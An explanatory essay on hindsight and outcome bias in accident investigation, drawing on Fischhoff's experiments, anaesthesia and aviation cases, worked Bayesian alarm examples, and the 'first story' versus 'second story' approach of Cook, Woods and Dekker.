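# Hindsight bias in accident investigation and the "second story" approach

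## Accident investigation and the label "human error"

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Accident investigators constantly face this bias because they work backwards from a known outcome, such as a plane crash or a patient's death. The pilots and nurses involved had to act without knowing the outcome or which of the many things in front of them would turn out to matter. Since about 1980, a group of safety researchers has argued that this difference leads investigators to fault people for missing warnings that were unclear at the time. They want investigators to look for what they call the "second story", an account of why the action made sense to the person who took it.

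### What an investigation is for

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, has detailed rules for accident investigations. Its *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010) defines an investigation as gathering and analysing information, drawing conclusions about causes or contributing factors and, where appropriate, making safety recommendations. The resulting report sets out the sequence of events, identifies what led to the accident and recommends changes to someone who can make them, such as an airline or a manufacturer. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a flow chart from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists deadlines of 30 days for a preliminary report of the facts and 12 months for a public final report, with an interim statement on each anniversary if the investigation continues.

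Under ICAO's rules, the sole aim of accident investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and the rules expressly exclude apportioning "blame or liability". ICAO defines causes to include actions, omissions, events and conditions, and identifying a cause does not imply fault.

Unlike an accident investigation, a criminal trial or disciplinary hearing has to end in a decision about a person. A trial settles whether a particular person broke the law, and a disciplinary hearing settles whether an employee broke a rule and what should follow. An investigation can do its job without finding anyone at fault, and it can list a pilot's action among the causes while leaving open whether the pilot deserves a penalty. In 1994 ICAO added a rule separating investigations from judicial or administrative proceedings about blame. In 2010 it strengthened that rule and added a provision against disclosing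 the names of the people involved.

According to a note in the same document, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Two crews can make the same mistake in the same conditions, and one crashes while the other lands safely.

### Why the finding was so often human error

For decades, investigators in many industries have often attributed accidents to human error. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) cites surveys that attributed 70 to 75 per cent of anaesthesia incidents to the human element, and aviation surveys that attributed over 70 per cent to the crew. A later review, *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), found that people still quoted figures between 50 and 90 per cent, depending on the industry. The figure usually quoted for American roads is 94 per cent.

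Investigations often settle on "human error" partly because there is almost always someone who could be blamed. *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure* (Woods and Cook, 1999) describes a search for causes that typically stopped at the person or group closest to the accident who, in hindsight, could have acted differently. It is easy to imagine a pilot doing something else, whereas the equipment had passed its tests and met the applicable standards. Telling operators to be more careful also costs little, while a finding against a plant's design means that its owners should change something they have already spent heavily on.

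The percentages of accidents attributed to human error count judgements made after bad outcomes, when someone decided to record a person's action as the cause. They don't measure how unreliable people are, because nobody checked how often similar actions had caused no harm on uneventful days. Woods and colleagues make the related complaint that people rarely apply the label except after an accident or a near miss, so they nearly always know the outcome when they apply it.

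Researchers had early reasons to doubt the label. During the Second World War, the US Army air force's B-17 bombers crashed on landing more often than they should have. According to Read and colleagues, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, and that pilots operated them in sequence during the busiest part of the flight. Pilots were retracting the gear when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge shape on the other so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. In 1947, Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones extended this work to many other cockpit mistakes, and they put "pilot error" in quotation marks. Read and colleagues report that the errors virtually disappeared once the designs changed.

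According to Read and colleagues, human error became a focus of accident investigations in the 1970s, alongside the equipment failures that engineers were used to looking for. Three Mile Island was one of the accidents behind this shift, but it also turned a number of researchers against the label "human error".

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, cooling water escaped, and part of the reactor's core melted. The valve had stuck open once before, a year earlier, and the control room had had an indicator light for it since then. But the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The operators also had no specific training in the dangers of saturation, when the water around the core reaches its boiling point, and they did not recognise what it meant when it occurred.

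The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators had made some improper decisions and taken some improper actions, which turned what should have been a minor incident into a major one. It also found that equipment failures had helped to hide the plant's condition from them and that deficient training had left them unprepared. In 1980 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed eight investigative reports on the accident. According to its review, *Three Mile Island*, most investigators blamed a combination of malfunctioning equipment, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had known about many of these deficiencies for some time.

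"Operator error" accurately described part of what happened, but it left out the light, the training and the regulator. Researchers began meeting to discuss how useful the term was. John Senders and Ann Crichton-Harris organised a conference in Maine in 1980, and a NATO conference on human error followed in 1983. David Woods wrote a position paper for the NATO conference calling for a look "behind human error", and Erik Hollnagel questioned whether human error existed as a phenomenon at all.

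### The people behind the argument

Woods, a cognitive systems engineer at Ohio State University, has studied how people and machines work together in cockpits, nuclear control rooms and operating theatres. He is the first author of *Behind Human Error*. Richard Cook was an anaesthesiologist who had designed monitoring systems for operating rooms before medical school. His best-known work is a very short treatise, *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), which argues among other things that practitioners usually stop the developing failures that get past the designed safeguards. Sidney Dekker works on human factors, the study of how equipment and working conditions shape what people do, and wrote *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002), a handbook for investigators.

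They built on the work of two older researchers. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, contributed the principle that an investigation should start with an error. James Reason, a British psychologist, contributed much of the vocabulary, including "latent failures", which are faults that stay in a system without effect until something triggers them. At Three Mile Island, for instance, a maintenance error had made the emergency feedwater system unavailable before the accident began.

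The group is not uniform. Le Coze (2022), in *The 'new view' of human error*, traces the school to Rasmussen, Hollnagel and Woods in the 1980s and 1990s and treats Reason's approach as a different one. On his account, Dekker turned the school's ideas into a slogan, the "new view", in the early 2000s, and soon afterwards argued against Reason's legacy more radically than his predecessors had. Le Coze also finds that the slogan now covers several different programmes and has drawn criticism from safety research and neighbouring fields such as the sociology of safety.

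### Error as cause, error as symptom

Dekker contrasts a "new view" with an "old view", names that favour the new one. *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* quotes people who held the old view, including the aviation writer Tony Kern, who in 1999 called rogue pilots "a silent menace", undisciplined people who put their egos above everything and endanger everyone they fly over. In the old view, human error causes many accidents, the systems people work in are basically safe, and unreliable people are the main threat to those systems. It follows that an organisation can improve safety by selecting and training its staff well, giving them clear procedures, disciplining those who ignore them and automating what it can.

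In the second view, an error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. Systems are not inherently safe, because the people working in them have to pursue several goals at once, including punctuality and low cost. People therefore have to create safety as they work. Errors result from people's tools, tasks and surroundings, so those need to change.

*Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, opens with a case from astronomy. In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. The astronomer Bessel later studied the discrepancy and found that observers differed widely. The method required them to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw against a hairline in the telescope, and people do this differently. Astronomers made their observations more accurate by changing their instruments and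 methods, and firing Kinnebrook had not contributed to this.

The case of ValuJet Flight 592 shows how much the two views can differ. The plane crashed after take-off from Miami in 1996, killing 110 people, because oxygen generators in its cargo hold had caught fire. Employees of SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had not fitted the generators with shipping caps. The editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology* called this "willful negligence" and supported the prosecutors who brought charges. Dekker responds with the journalist William Langewiesche's description of the job. Seventy-two workers had logged 910 hours replacing the generators. Their work card told them to cap any generator that had not been "expended". The ones they were removing were "expired", meaning past their approved life, but most mechanics would have had to stop and think to realize that an expired generator could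 still be ready to fire. There were also no shipping caps available in Miami.

Nobody disputes that the caps were missing. On the first view, the inquiry is nearly complete, and the remaining question is what to do about the mechanics. On the second view, it has barely started, and investigators should next examine the wording of the card and the empty shelf in the stores.

Dekker calls the two views almost totally irreconcilable. That seems too strong as a description of what people believe, and some of his own evidence counts against it. He quotes Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who developed a widely used scheme for classifying errors, saying that writing accidents off to pilot error is "overly simplistic, if not naive". He then criticises their scheme for leading back to judging people anyway. If he is right, very few specialists now defend the first view in principle, and the disagreement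 is over what investigators do in practice when they have to classify actions under headings such as "poor decision".

### Sharp end and blunt end

Investigators who take the second view also consider people who were nowhere near the accident. Reason distinguishes between the sharp end and the blunt end. The sharp end consists of the people who act directly on the hazardous process, such as pilots, plant operators, surgeons and nurses. The blunt end consists of the managers, designers and regulators who set the conditions those people work under.

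If a nurse on a night shift sets an infusion pump to ten times the prescribed rate, she is at the sharp end because she is operating the pump and caring for the patient. The people at the blunt end did not touch the pump that night, but any of them could have made the slip less likely. They include the engineer who designed a keypad on which the decimal point is easy to miss, the hospital administrator who bought two models of pump that work differently, and the nursing manager who left one nurse to cover the ward. An inquiry that ends with the nurse will recommend more care or more training, but the next nurse will use the same keypad. Reason's summary, which Woods and Cook quote, is that operators tend to be "the inheritors of system defects".

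An investigator who looks beyond the operator's error risks finding a new culprit further up the hierarchy. The foreword to *Behind Human Error* illustrates this with a parable. An operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some enlightened people arrive and explain that the real failures were the managers' and designers'. The managers protest that they could not have known the consequences and had budgets and deadlines to meet. Someone in the crowd then reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight, and they have no good reply. Dekker, in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, likewise insists that looking at the whole system is no excuse for pushing blame up the hierarchy. A keypad that looks negligent after an overdose may have looked ordinary when the engineer approved it, so the argument about hindsight applies to the engineer as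 well as the nurse.

### The claim about hindsight

An investigator who knows the outcome of an accident can easily pick out the cues that mattered, meaning the pieces of information that were available at the time and bore on what was happening. To the people involved, the same cues were ambiguous or were mixed in with many others that pointed elsewhere. According to Woods and colleagues, knowing the outcome makes it seem that the participants overlooked what should have been obvious, and the account omits the dilemmas they faced. The investigator then concludes that someone was careless, and the organisation learns the wrong lesson.

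The argument about hindsight bias in accident investigation involves two claims. The first is that knowing the outcome changes what looks obvious, which psychologists have studied in experiments since the 1970s. The second is that this bias makes investigations go wrong and leaves organisations less safe than they could have been. The second claim does not necessarily follow from the first. An investigator at Three Mile Island might have badly overestimated how easy it was to tell that the valve was open, and still have recommended a light that showed the valve's actual position.

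## How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Knowing an outcome can distort judgements of how likely or foreseeable an event was (hindsight bias) and judgements of decisions (outcome bias). In outcome bias, people rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even though the person who made it could not have known that it would. The two biases usually appear together after an accident, and writers often confuse them, but either can occur alone.

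In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes a study that showed hindsight bias without outcome bias, since nobody was rating a decision. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

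To isolate outcome bias, an experiment has to fix the probabilities in advance. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. In one version the man lived and in the other he died. Readers of both versions knew that the risk had been 8 per cent, so overestimating the risk could not explain any lower rating of the physician's decision when the man died.

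### Three forms of hindsight bias

In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three forms of the bias. Suppose a pump fails and floods a basement. The maintenance supervisor may remember having called the pump doubtful in March, when she actually said it would probably last the year (memory distortion). She may think that a pump in that condition was bound to fail (inevitability), or that she could have predicted the failure (foreseeability).

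Hindsight bias can distort people's memory of their earlier judgements, make an outcome seem inevitable, or make it seem foreseeable, and these effects can occur separately. An investigator may think that a crash was bound to happen and still accept that nobody, himself included, could have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs cite experimental evidence for this separation but call it sparse. Memory distortion is more of a problem for witnesses, because an investigator who arrives after the accident has no earlier judgement to misremember. Investigators are mainly prone to the other two effects.

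### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism". In his first experiment, about 370 students at two Israeli universities read short accounts of unfamiliar events and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One account described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account, while others also read a sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had happened. The reported outcome varied between groups, so most of these reports were false.

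Students who were not told an outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, and those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. The average for a Gurka victory was 21.3 per cent among students told no outcome and 38.4 per cent among those who read that the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across his events and groups, and in every one the students who had read the outcome rated it more likely. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Only 2.1 per cent of the students given an outcome assigned it a probability of 100 per cent.

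The students also rated the relevance of each sentence in the account on a seven-point scale. One sentence said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of students, those who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78, those who believed that the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11, and those who were not told an outcome rated it 4.28. The relevance students saw in the same information varied with the outcome they believed. This may be the paper's most important result for accident research, because the sentences are much like the cues in front of an operator.

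The students might have learned something from the outcome, so none of this proves that they were wrong. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. In a third experiment, 94 students tried to guess how other students, who had not learned the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. An investigator asking what a pilot ought to have expected has much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

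Fischhoff's explanation is that people immediately fit the outcome into what else they know about the event, so easily that they don't notice. He compares working back from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could get lost. Roese and Vohs add that knowing an outcome strengthens memories that agree with it. They describe a study by Carli in which people read about a romantic encounter, and some read that it ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that ending misremembered details in ways that fitted it.

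According to Roese and Vohs, the bias also grows when people have a good causal explanation for the outcome. This is a problem for accident investigators, whose job is to produce one. Even an account written with sympathy for the operator can make the accident look inevitable.

### Rating the decision

Baron and Hershey gave their first set of medical cases to 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania. The students rated each decision from −3, "incorrect and inexcusable", to 3, "clearly correct". A physician's decision to operate on a man with chest pain received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when they succeeded. Each student saw both versions of each case, and many said that they had repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the effect.

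When the experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but those four rated successful decisions between 0.29 and 1.43 points higher than unsuccessful ones.

Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment, with 111 students, addressed the possibility that students judged by the outcome because they had little else to go on. Another student chose between an ordinary deck of cards, half of it red, and a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards. A red card won money for both students. In some versions, the other student tried the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a loss but was a mistake after a win, because a red card suggests that the mystery deck is rich in red cards. Even so, the students tended to reward luck over judgement. When the other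 student won, switched and won again, 13 students became more willing to let this person choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the other student lost, switched and lost again, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with 692 people online, but had different people judge the successes and the failures. Outcomes again affected the ratings.

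In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) came closer to expert accident review than studies in which students rate invented cases. They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Then 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

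The share of anaesthetists' ratings that were "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the anaesthetists gave harsher ratings when the injury was more severe. Hugh and Dekker (2009), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, point out that a severe outcome also made the anaesthetists more willing to give a judgement at all.

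Hugh and Dekker treat this as outcome bias, which probably explains most of it. But an anaesthetist who reads that a patient suffered permanent brain damage may also come to think the damage had been likely, which is hindsight bias. The experiment can't separate the two, though the distinction hardly matters to a doctor facing a review board.

Legal researchers have studied the same problem, because courts are supposed to judge defendants on what they could reasonably have known. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) compared foresight and hindsight judgements of a flood precaution. Roese and Vohs list this study among those that found hindsight bias in judgements of a defendant's past conduct.

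### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely, which they called small. It means that knowing the outcome accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39, measured as the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If one person who knows the outcome and one who doesn't each give an estimate, the person who knows will give the higher estimate about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias. The two results nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 on Guilbault's scale.

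Both analyses found larger effects for "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Accidents are real events with bad outcomes, so these findings suggest that the usual bias in probability estimates after an accident may be smaller than the pooled figure. A small average bias can still change some verdicts. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the share of people who might decide differently because of the bias could be as low as zero, with an upper limit between 7 and 27 per cent, depending on how familiar the task is and what people learn about the outcome.

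Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran a very close replication with 890 people. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives their effect as 0.60, larger than the pooled average. In Brazil, Seda and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Hindsight Bias*, registered their plan in advance, tested 431 people and found no significant difference. Combining all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024), but its title and wording are so close to the Brazilian preprint's that the two may report the same data.

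One failed replication does not outweigh two meta-analyses and a larger successful replication, but it suggests that this task, which uses short historical passages, doesn't produce the bias everywhere. The evidence from the Nixon study and the medical cases does not depend on that task.

There seems to be no published experiment on professional accident investigators. The nearest evidence comes from other professions that review bad events. The best example is Caplan's study of anaesthetists, and *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) extends the research to forensic mental health. Investigators might be less biased than anaesthetists because they have training and months to work in, or more biased because they see the wreckage.

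### The alarm that was always ringing

Even an investigator with neither bias can go wrong by looking only at accidents. Take an alarm in a chemical plant, with numbers invented for illustration. An accident happens on 1 shift in 10,000. The alarm sounds before 99 per cent of accidents, and it also sounds on 2 per cent of the shifts when nothing is wrong. Over a million shifts, that gives:

| | Accident | No accident | Total |
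|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 99 | 19,998 | 20,097 |
| No alarm | 1 | 979,902 | 979,903 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The investigator reads the accident files, which are the left-hand column. The alarm sounded in 99 of the 100, so it looks like an excellent warning that operators kept ignoring. The operator on shift has only the top row to go by. Out of 20,097 alarms, 99 came before an accident. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given an event into the probability of the event given the evidence, gives the same answer:

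P(accident | alarm) = P(alarm | accident) × P(accident) ÷ P(alarm)

= 0.99 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.020097

≈ 0.0049

So the alarm sounds before 99 per cent of accidents, but the chance that any given alarm will be followed by an accident is about half of 1 per cent, or 1 in 203. An operator who works 200 shifts a year will hear it about four times a year. After ten years and 40 alarms, there is roughly an 82 per cent chance that none of them came before an accident.

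This calculation rules out the argument that the operator must have known because the alarm was sounding. Whether the operator was right to ignore the alarm depends on costs. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if an accident costs more than about 203 times as much as a stop. If an accident costs $100 million, stopping every time is well worth it at $10,000 per stop, but not at $1 million.

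The false alarm rate also changes what the investigator should recommend. Telling operators to take the alarm seriously still leaves them with 202 false alarms for every real one. If engineers cut the false alarms to a hundredth of their present number, an alarm would mean a 33 per cent chance of an accident, and few operators would ignore it. To find the false alarm rate, the investigator has to count the alarms on uneventful shifts, which accident files do not include.

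### When it is rational to revise

A serious objection to calling all of this bias is that outcomes are evidence. If a bridge collapses, it was probably weaker than people thought, and a good engineer would raise her estimate of the risk. Fischhoff accepts the point. He imagines a judge who has seen four wars exactly like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkas won. If the Gurkas win a fifth, the judge may properly raise the probability of a Gurka win above 50 per cent. Based on simple frequency, it should be 60 per cent, or three wins in five.

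How much an accident should change a risk estimate depends on how well people knew the risk beforehand. In the chemical plant, one more accident on top of 100 in a million shifts raises the estimated risk by only about 1 per cent of its former value. Suppose instead that engineers are fitting a new valve, again with invented numbers. They think there is a 90 per cent chance that it comes from a good batch, whose valves fail once in 10,000 uses, and a 10 per cent chance that it comes from a bad batch, whose valves fail once in 100. Their overall estimate of the risk of failure on the first use is about 1 in 900. If the valve does fail on the first use, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it came from a bad batch from 10 to about 92 per cent. The estimated risk of failure then rises to about 1 in 110, more than eight times the earlier estimate.

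Revising the estimated risk from 1 in 900 to 1 in 110 after the failure can be entirely correct as a judgement of how dangerous the valve was. But the risk the engineers could have known about before they used it was still 1 in 900. Anyone who judges their decision using 1 in 110 is holding them to information that the failure produced.

Fischhoff's second and third experiments asked people to answer as if the outcome were unknown, and they still revised their estimates. The objection that it is reasonable to revise an estimate after learning the outcome therefore applies only to his first experiment. Roese and Vohs similarly argue that it is sensible to use hindsight for current actions and future plans, but a mistake to use it to judge people who didn't have it.

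Baron and Hershey identify one exception, which is that an outcome can be a clue to what the decision maker knew. If all anyone knows about a decision is that a space shuttle was lost, it is reasonable to suspect that the decision was bad, perhaps because someone ignored a warning. This is a good reason to open an inquiry. Once the inquiry has established what people knew, though, the outcome is no longer needed as a clue and should not affect the judgement.

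The bias may also be a by-product of useful learning. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) taught people the true values of some objects and found that their estimates for new objects of the same kind improved. The same people also misremembered their old estimates as closer to the truth. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* follows up this work. Dekker has similarly argued that hindsight helps people prepare for the next failure. If so, investigators cannot expect to get rid of the bias by trying harder, because they need the learning that comes with it.

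### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. Fischhoff's students knew that they were meant to set the outcome aside, but their bias shrank only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review, concluded that warnings have no discernible effect. Investigators who promise at the start of an inquiry report to avoid hindsight may therefore still be influenced by it.

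Considering other ways that events could have gone is more promising. Roese and Vohs conclude that people show less bias when they are prompted to think of other possible causes of an outcome. The 2025 review says only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help". Among the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues examined, those that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects. However, their comparison groups all such attempts together, which could hide one that works, and it covers research only up to 2004. Considering alternatives probably helps somewhat, but nobody should rely on it alone.

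The surest remedy is to use reviewers who, like Fischhoff's students who read only the account, don't know the outcome and so have no knowledge of it to set aside. This is hard to arrange. Hugh and Dekker describe defence lawyers who send X-rays to an expert without saying what happened to the patient, but the expert can tell from the lawyer's involvement that something did. One radiologist said that whenever an attorney sends him films, his only question is "what was missed on these films?"

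For radiology, Hugh and Dekker propose slipping the disputed films unannounced into a stack of routine ones. They quote a similar proposal from Austin for cervical smears. Ordinary screeners would examine the disputed slide among many normal and abnormal slides, without knowing a lawsuit was possible. Hugh and Dekker call the practice "utopian" and say Australian medico-legal reviewers almost never follow it. They cite no trial of how well it works.

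A plane crash is harder to disguise than a slide, but an investigator could cut the record off a few minutes before the crash, mix it with records from uneventful flights, and ask experienced pilots what they would do next. Including uneventful flights is as important as cutting the record, because pilots who know that every record ends in a crash will look for the cause. If an AI model made the decisions, a fresh copy that has not seen the outcome can review them.

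## First stories and second stories

The terms "first story" and "second story" come from a workshop in Chicago in December 1997. The National Patient Safety Foundation, then a new American organisation, invited about 20 researchers and as many people from health care to discuss what other industries had learned about accidents. Cook and Woods wrote up the discussion in *A Tale of Two Stories* (1998) with Charlotte Miller, who had organised the workshop.

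A first story is the simple account people put together after an accident. It ends with a person's error as the cause. A second story starts from that error and explains why the action made sense at the time and what in the wider system shaped it.

Cook and Woods illustrated first stories with "celebrated" accidents, such as the case of Willie King in Florida, whose surgeon amputated the wrong leg. They illustrated second stories with three less famous problems that researchers had studied at length. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of what anyone knew about the celebrated accidents came from newspapers, whose reports would be less thorough than months of research in any case. One of the less famous cases avoids this difficulty, because people had told a first story about it before the researchers worked out a second.

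### One case told twice

An anaesthesia team wrongly assembled a computerised infusion device, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, and used it during a heart operation. A drug that lowers blood pressure ran freely into the patient, whose pressure fell too far. The team gave other drugs to raise it, and only later noticed that the infusion bag was empty. The patient suffered no lasting harm. The manufacturer and the senior practitioners blamed operator error, and someone remarked that "you can't make devices completely idiotproof". Other practitioners thought their own skill and vigilance would have protected them.

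Cook and other researchers were already studying how anaesthetists work. They interviewed the team within hours and tested how the device behaved. In their reconstruction, the team had set up several of these devices in advance. When the patient's blood pressure rose, an anaesthetist started the one that held the drug to lower it. The device sounded an alarm and displayed a message that nothing was flowing. An anaesthesiologist checked the tubing, saw that the valves between the devices and the patient were closed, and opened them all. By then the pressure had come down, so nobody restarted the device. As far as the anaesthesiologist knew, the infusion had never begun.

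In fact, only a closed valve had been holding the drug back, and opening it let the drug run into the patient. The display still showed no flow. The device's sensor hid the chamber where the team could have seen drops falling, and the foil that protected the drug from light hid how much was left in the bag. When the pressure dropped, the team checked the devices, saw that this one was not running and pressed its off button anyway. The button cut the power but did not block the flow. The team found the bag empty while preparing another infusion.

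A week later, a device of the same kind delivered a drug while its screen was blank, which everyone had thought impossible. This time one of the senior practitioners was using it. The researchers took the device away in its failed state. With the manufacturer's representative present, they varied the set-up of another device until it did the same thing. Two more incidents followed during the project, which lasted nearly nine months and had no funding. In its brief report to the US regulator, the manufacturer stated that the device had worked as designed and implied that the users had behaved erratically.

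### How a first story is made

Dekker describes four common reactions to failure in *Containing Your Reactions to Failure*, a chapter in a later edition of his handbook. People look back over a sequence of events (retrospective), set out what others could or should have done to avoid the outcome (counterfactual), fault them for not having done it (judgmental), and concentrate on whoever was closest to the mishap (proximal). These reactions explain most of the difference between the two accounts of the infusion case.

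An investigator who starts with the empty bag and works backwards will tend to find a simple sequence in which the team assembled the device wrongly, the drug ran freely, the pressure fell, and nobody looked at the bag. The team did not experience events that way, because they were managing a patient's circulation with several devices at once, and the faulty assembly could have happened long before it had any effect. By the time the pressure fell, they had good reason to think that this device was not involved.

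The investigator then picks out the evidence that fits the known outcome. The falling pressure now looks like a clear sign that the drug was flowing. The investigator tends to leave out the message that nothing was flowing, because it turned out to be misleading. But that message was probably the most direct cue available to the people who read it, and their behaviour is very hard to understand without it.

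Investigators make a judgement when they compare what people did with a procedure. Setting up the device took several steps that a user could omit or get wrong. Anyone who went through those steps after the incident would quickly find the mistake, and it would look like the explanation. But the researchers saw people misassemble the device in ordinary operations without any drug escaping, because the other conditions for an accident were absent. The mistake contributed to the incident, but users also made it on many days when no incident followed.

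The next part is a list of things the team could have done, such as checking the bag. In *They Should Have …*, another chapter of the handbook, Dekker warns against phrases like "they failed to" and "if only they had", which feel like explanations but describe something that did not happen. This is a fair criticism of "they failed to check the bag", which doesn't explain why experienced people left the bag alone. But it isn't a reason to avoid counterfactuals altogether, because anyone who claims that something caused an accident is also claiming that the accident would probably not have happened without it. The usefulness of a counterfactual depends on which event the investigator imagines changing. "If the off button had blocked the flow, the drug would have stopped" is probably the most useful one in this case.

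The first story of an accident usually stops at something that the nearest person did. Dekker suggests that people find it uncomfortable to look further, because a source of failure far from the accident calls the safety of the whole system into question and means that the accident could happen again. In *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, Woods and Cook (1998) call the first story "socially satisfying and organizationally safe". It gives practitioners who trust their own vigilance no reason to change anything.

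### From "if only" to the remedy

Morris, Moore and Sim (1999), in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, tested whether imagining how an accident could have gone differently affects what people decide to fix. Earlier research had found that people prefer to imagine a different human action, even when some other event played the same part in causing the outcome. It is easier to picture a worker acting differently than to picture a different machine, but that doesn't make the worker easier to change.

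They wrote a story about a factory that had started building a new lawn mower on its old assembly line. The mowers no longer arrived in a steady flow, so long-serving workers had begun "reaching up the line" to start on a mower before it was secured at their station. The foreman had warned them against this. One of them, Paul, lost his balance while reaching and knocked a mower onto delicate instruments, which stopped production for more than three hours.

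In a pilot study, 54 students read that the factory could afford either to change the workers, by retraining or replacing them, or to change their work environment. They rated the effectiveness of each remedy on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.31 for changing the workers and 5.51 for changing the environment. They also thought changing the workers was more likely to be counterproductive, and only 13 per cent rated changing the workers as the better plan.

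In the next study, 58 management students completed a sentence that began "If only" and ended with the accident not happening, and then proposed a remedy. Of the 27 who wished that Paul had not reached up the line, 15 (56 per cent) proposed changing the workers' behaviour. Of the 23 who wished that the line had been better designed, only 3 (13 per cent) did. Among 93 museum visitors who chose from ready-made answers, the corresponding figures were 49 and 21 per cent.

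To test whether people who already blamed Paul had simply given two answers to match, Morris and colleagues assigned another 62 students at random to complete a sentence about the worker, complete one about the assembly line, or go straight to the remedies. The share who favoured retraining over redesign was 24 per cent after the sentence about the worker, 12 per cent with no sentence and 9 per cent after the sentence about the line. When 73 other students did the tasks in the opposite order, the remedy they had written about made no difference to their "if only" thoughts. These thoughts therefore seem to influence the choice of remedy, rather than the reverse.

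The effect was modest. Even the students who had written about the worker rated redesigning the line slightly higher, on average, than changing the workers. They differed reliably from the students who had written about the line, but not from those who had written nothing. With about 20 people in each group, the gap between 12 and 24 per cent is two or three people. None of the students was an accident investigator. The story was also designed so that changing the workers would be the weaker remedy, and Morris and colleagues accept that in some kinds of accident it may be the best remedy or the only feasible one.

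Their findings are still evidence against a common practice in many industries, where managers respond to an accident by retracing the chain of events to find a "root cause". This encourages them to look for a single link whose removal would have broken the chain. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, compared three ways of reporting an accident, including a linear account and one that used a systems approach. They found that the choice strongly influenced the solutions readers proposed.

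### What a second story has to contain

A 200-page accident report can still be a first story. A second story has to cover the conflicting goals people faced, the adaptations that normally kept things working, the several factors that combined in the accident, and the vulnerability that remains.

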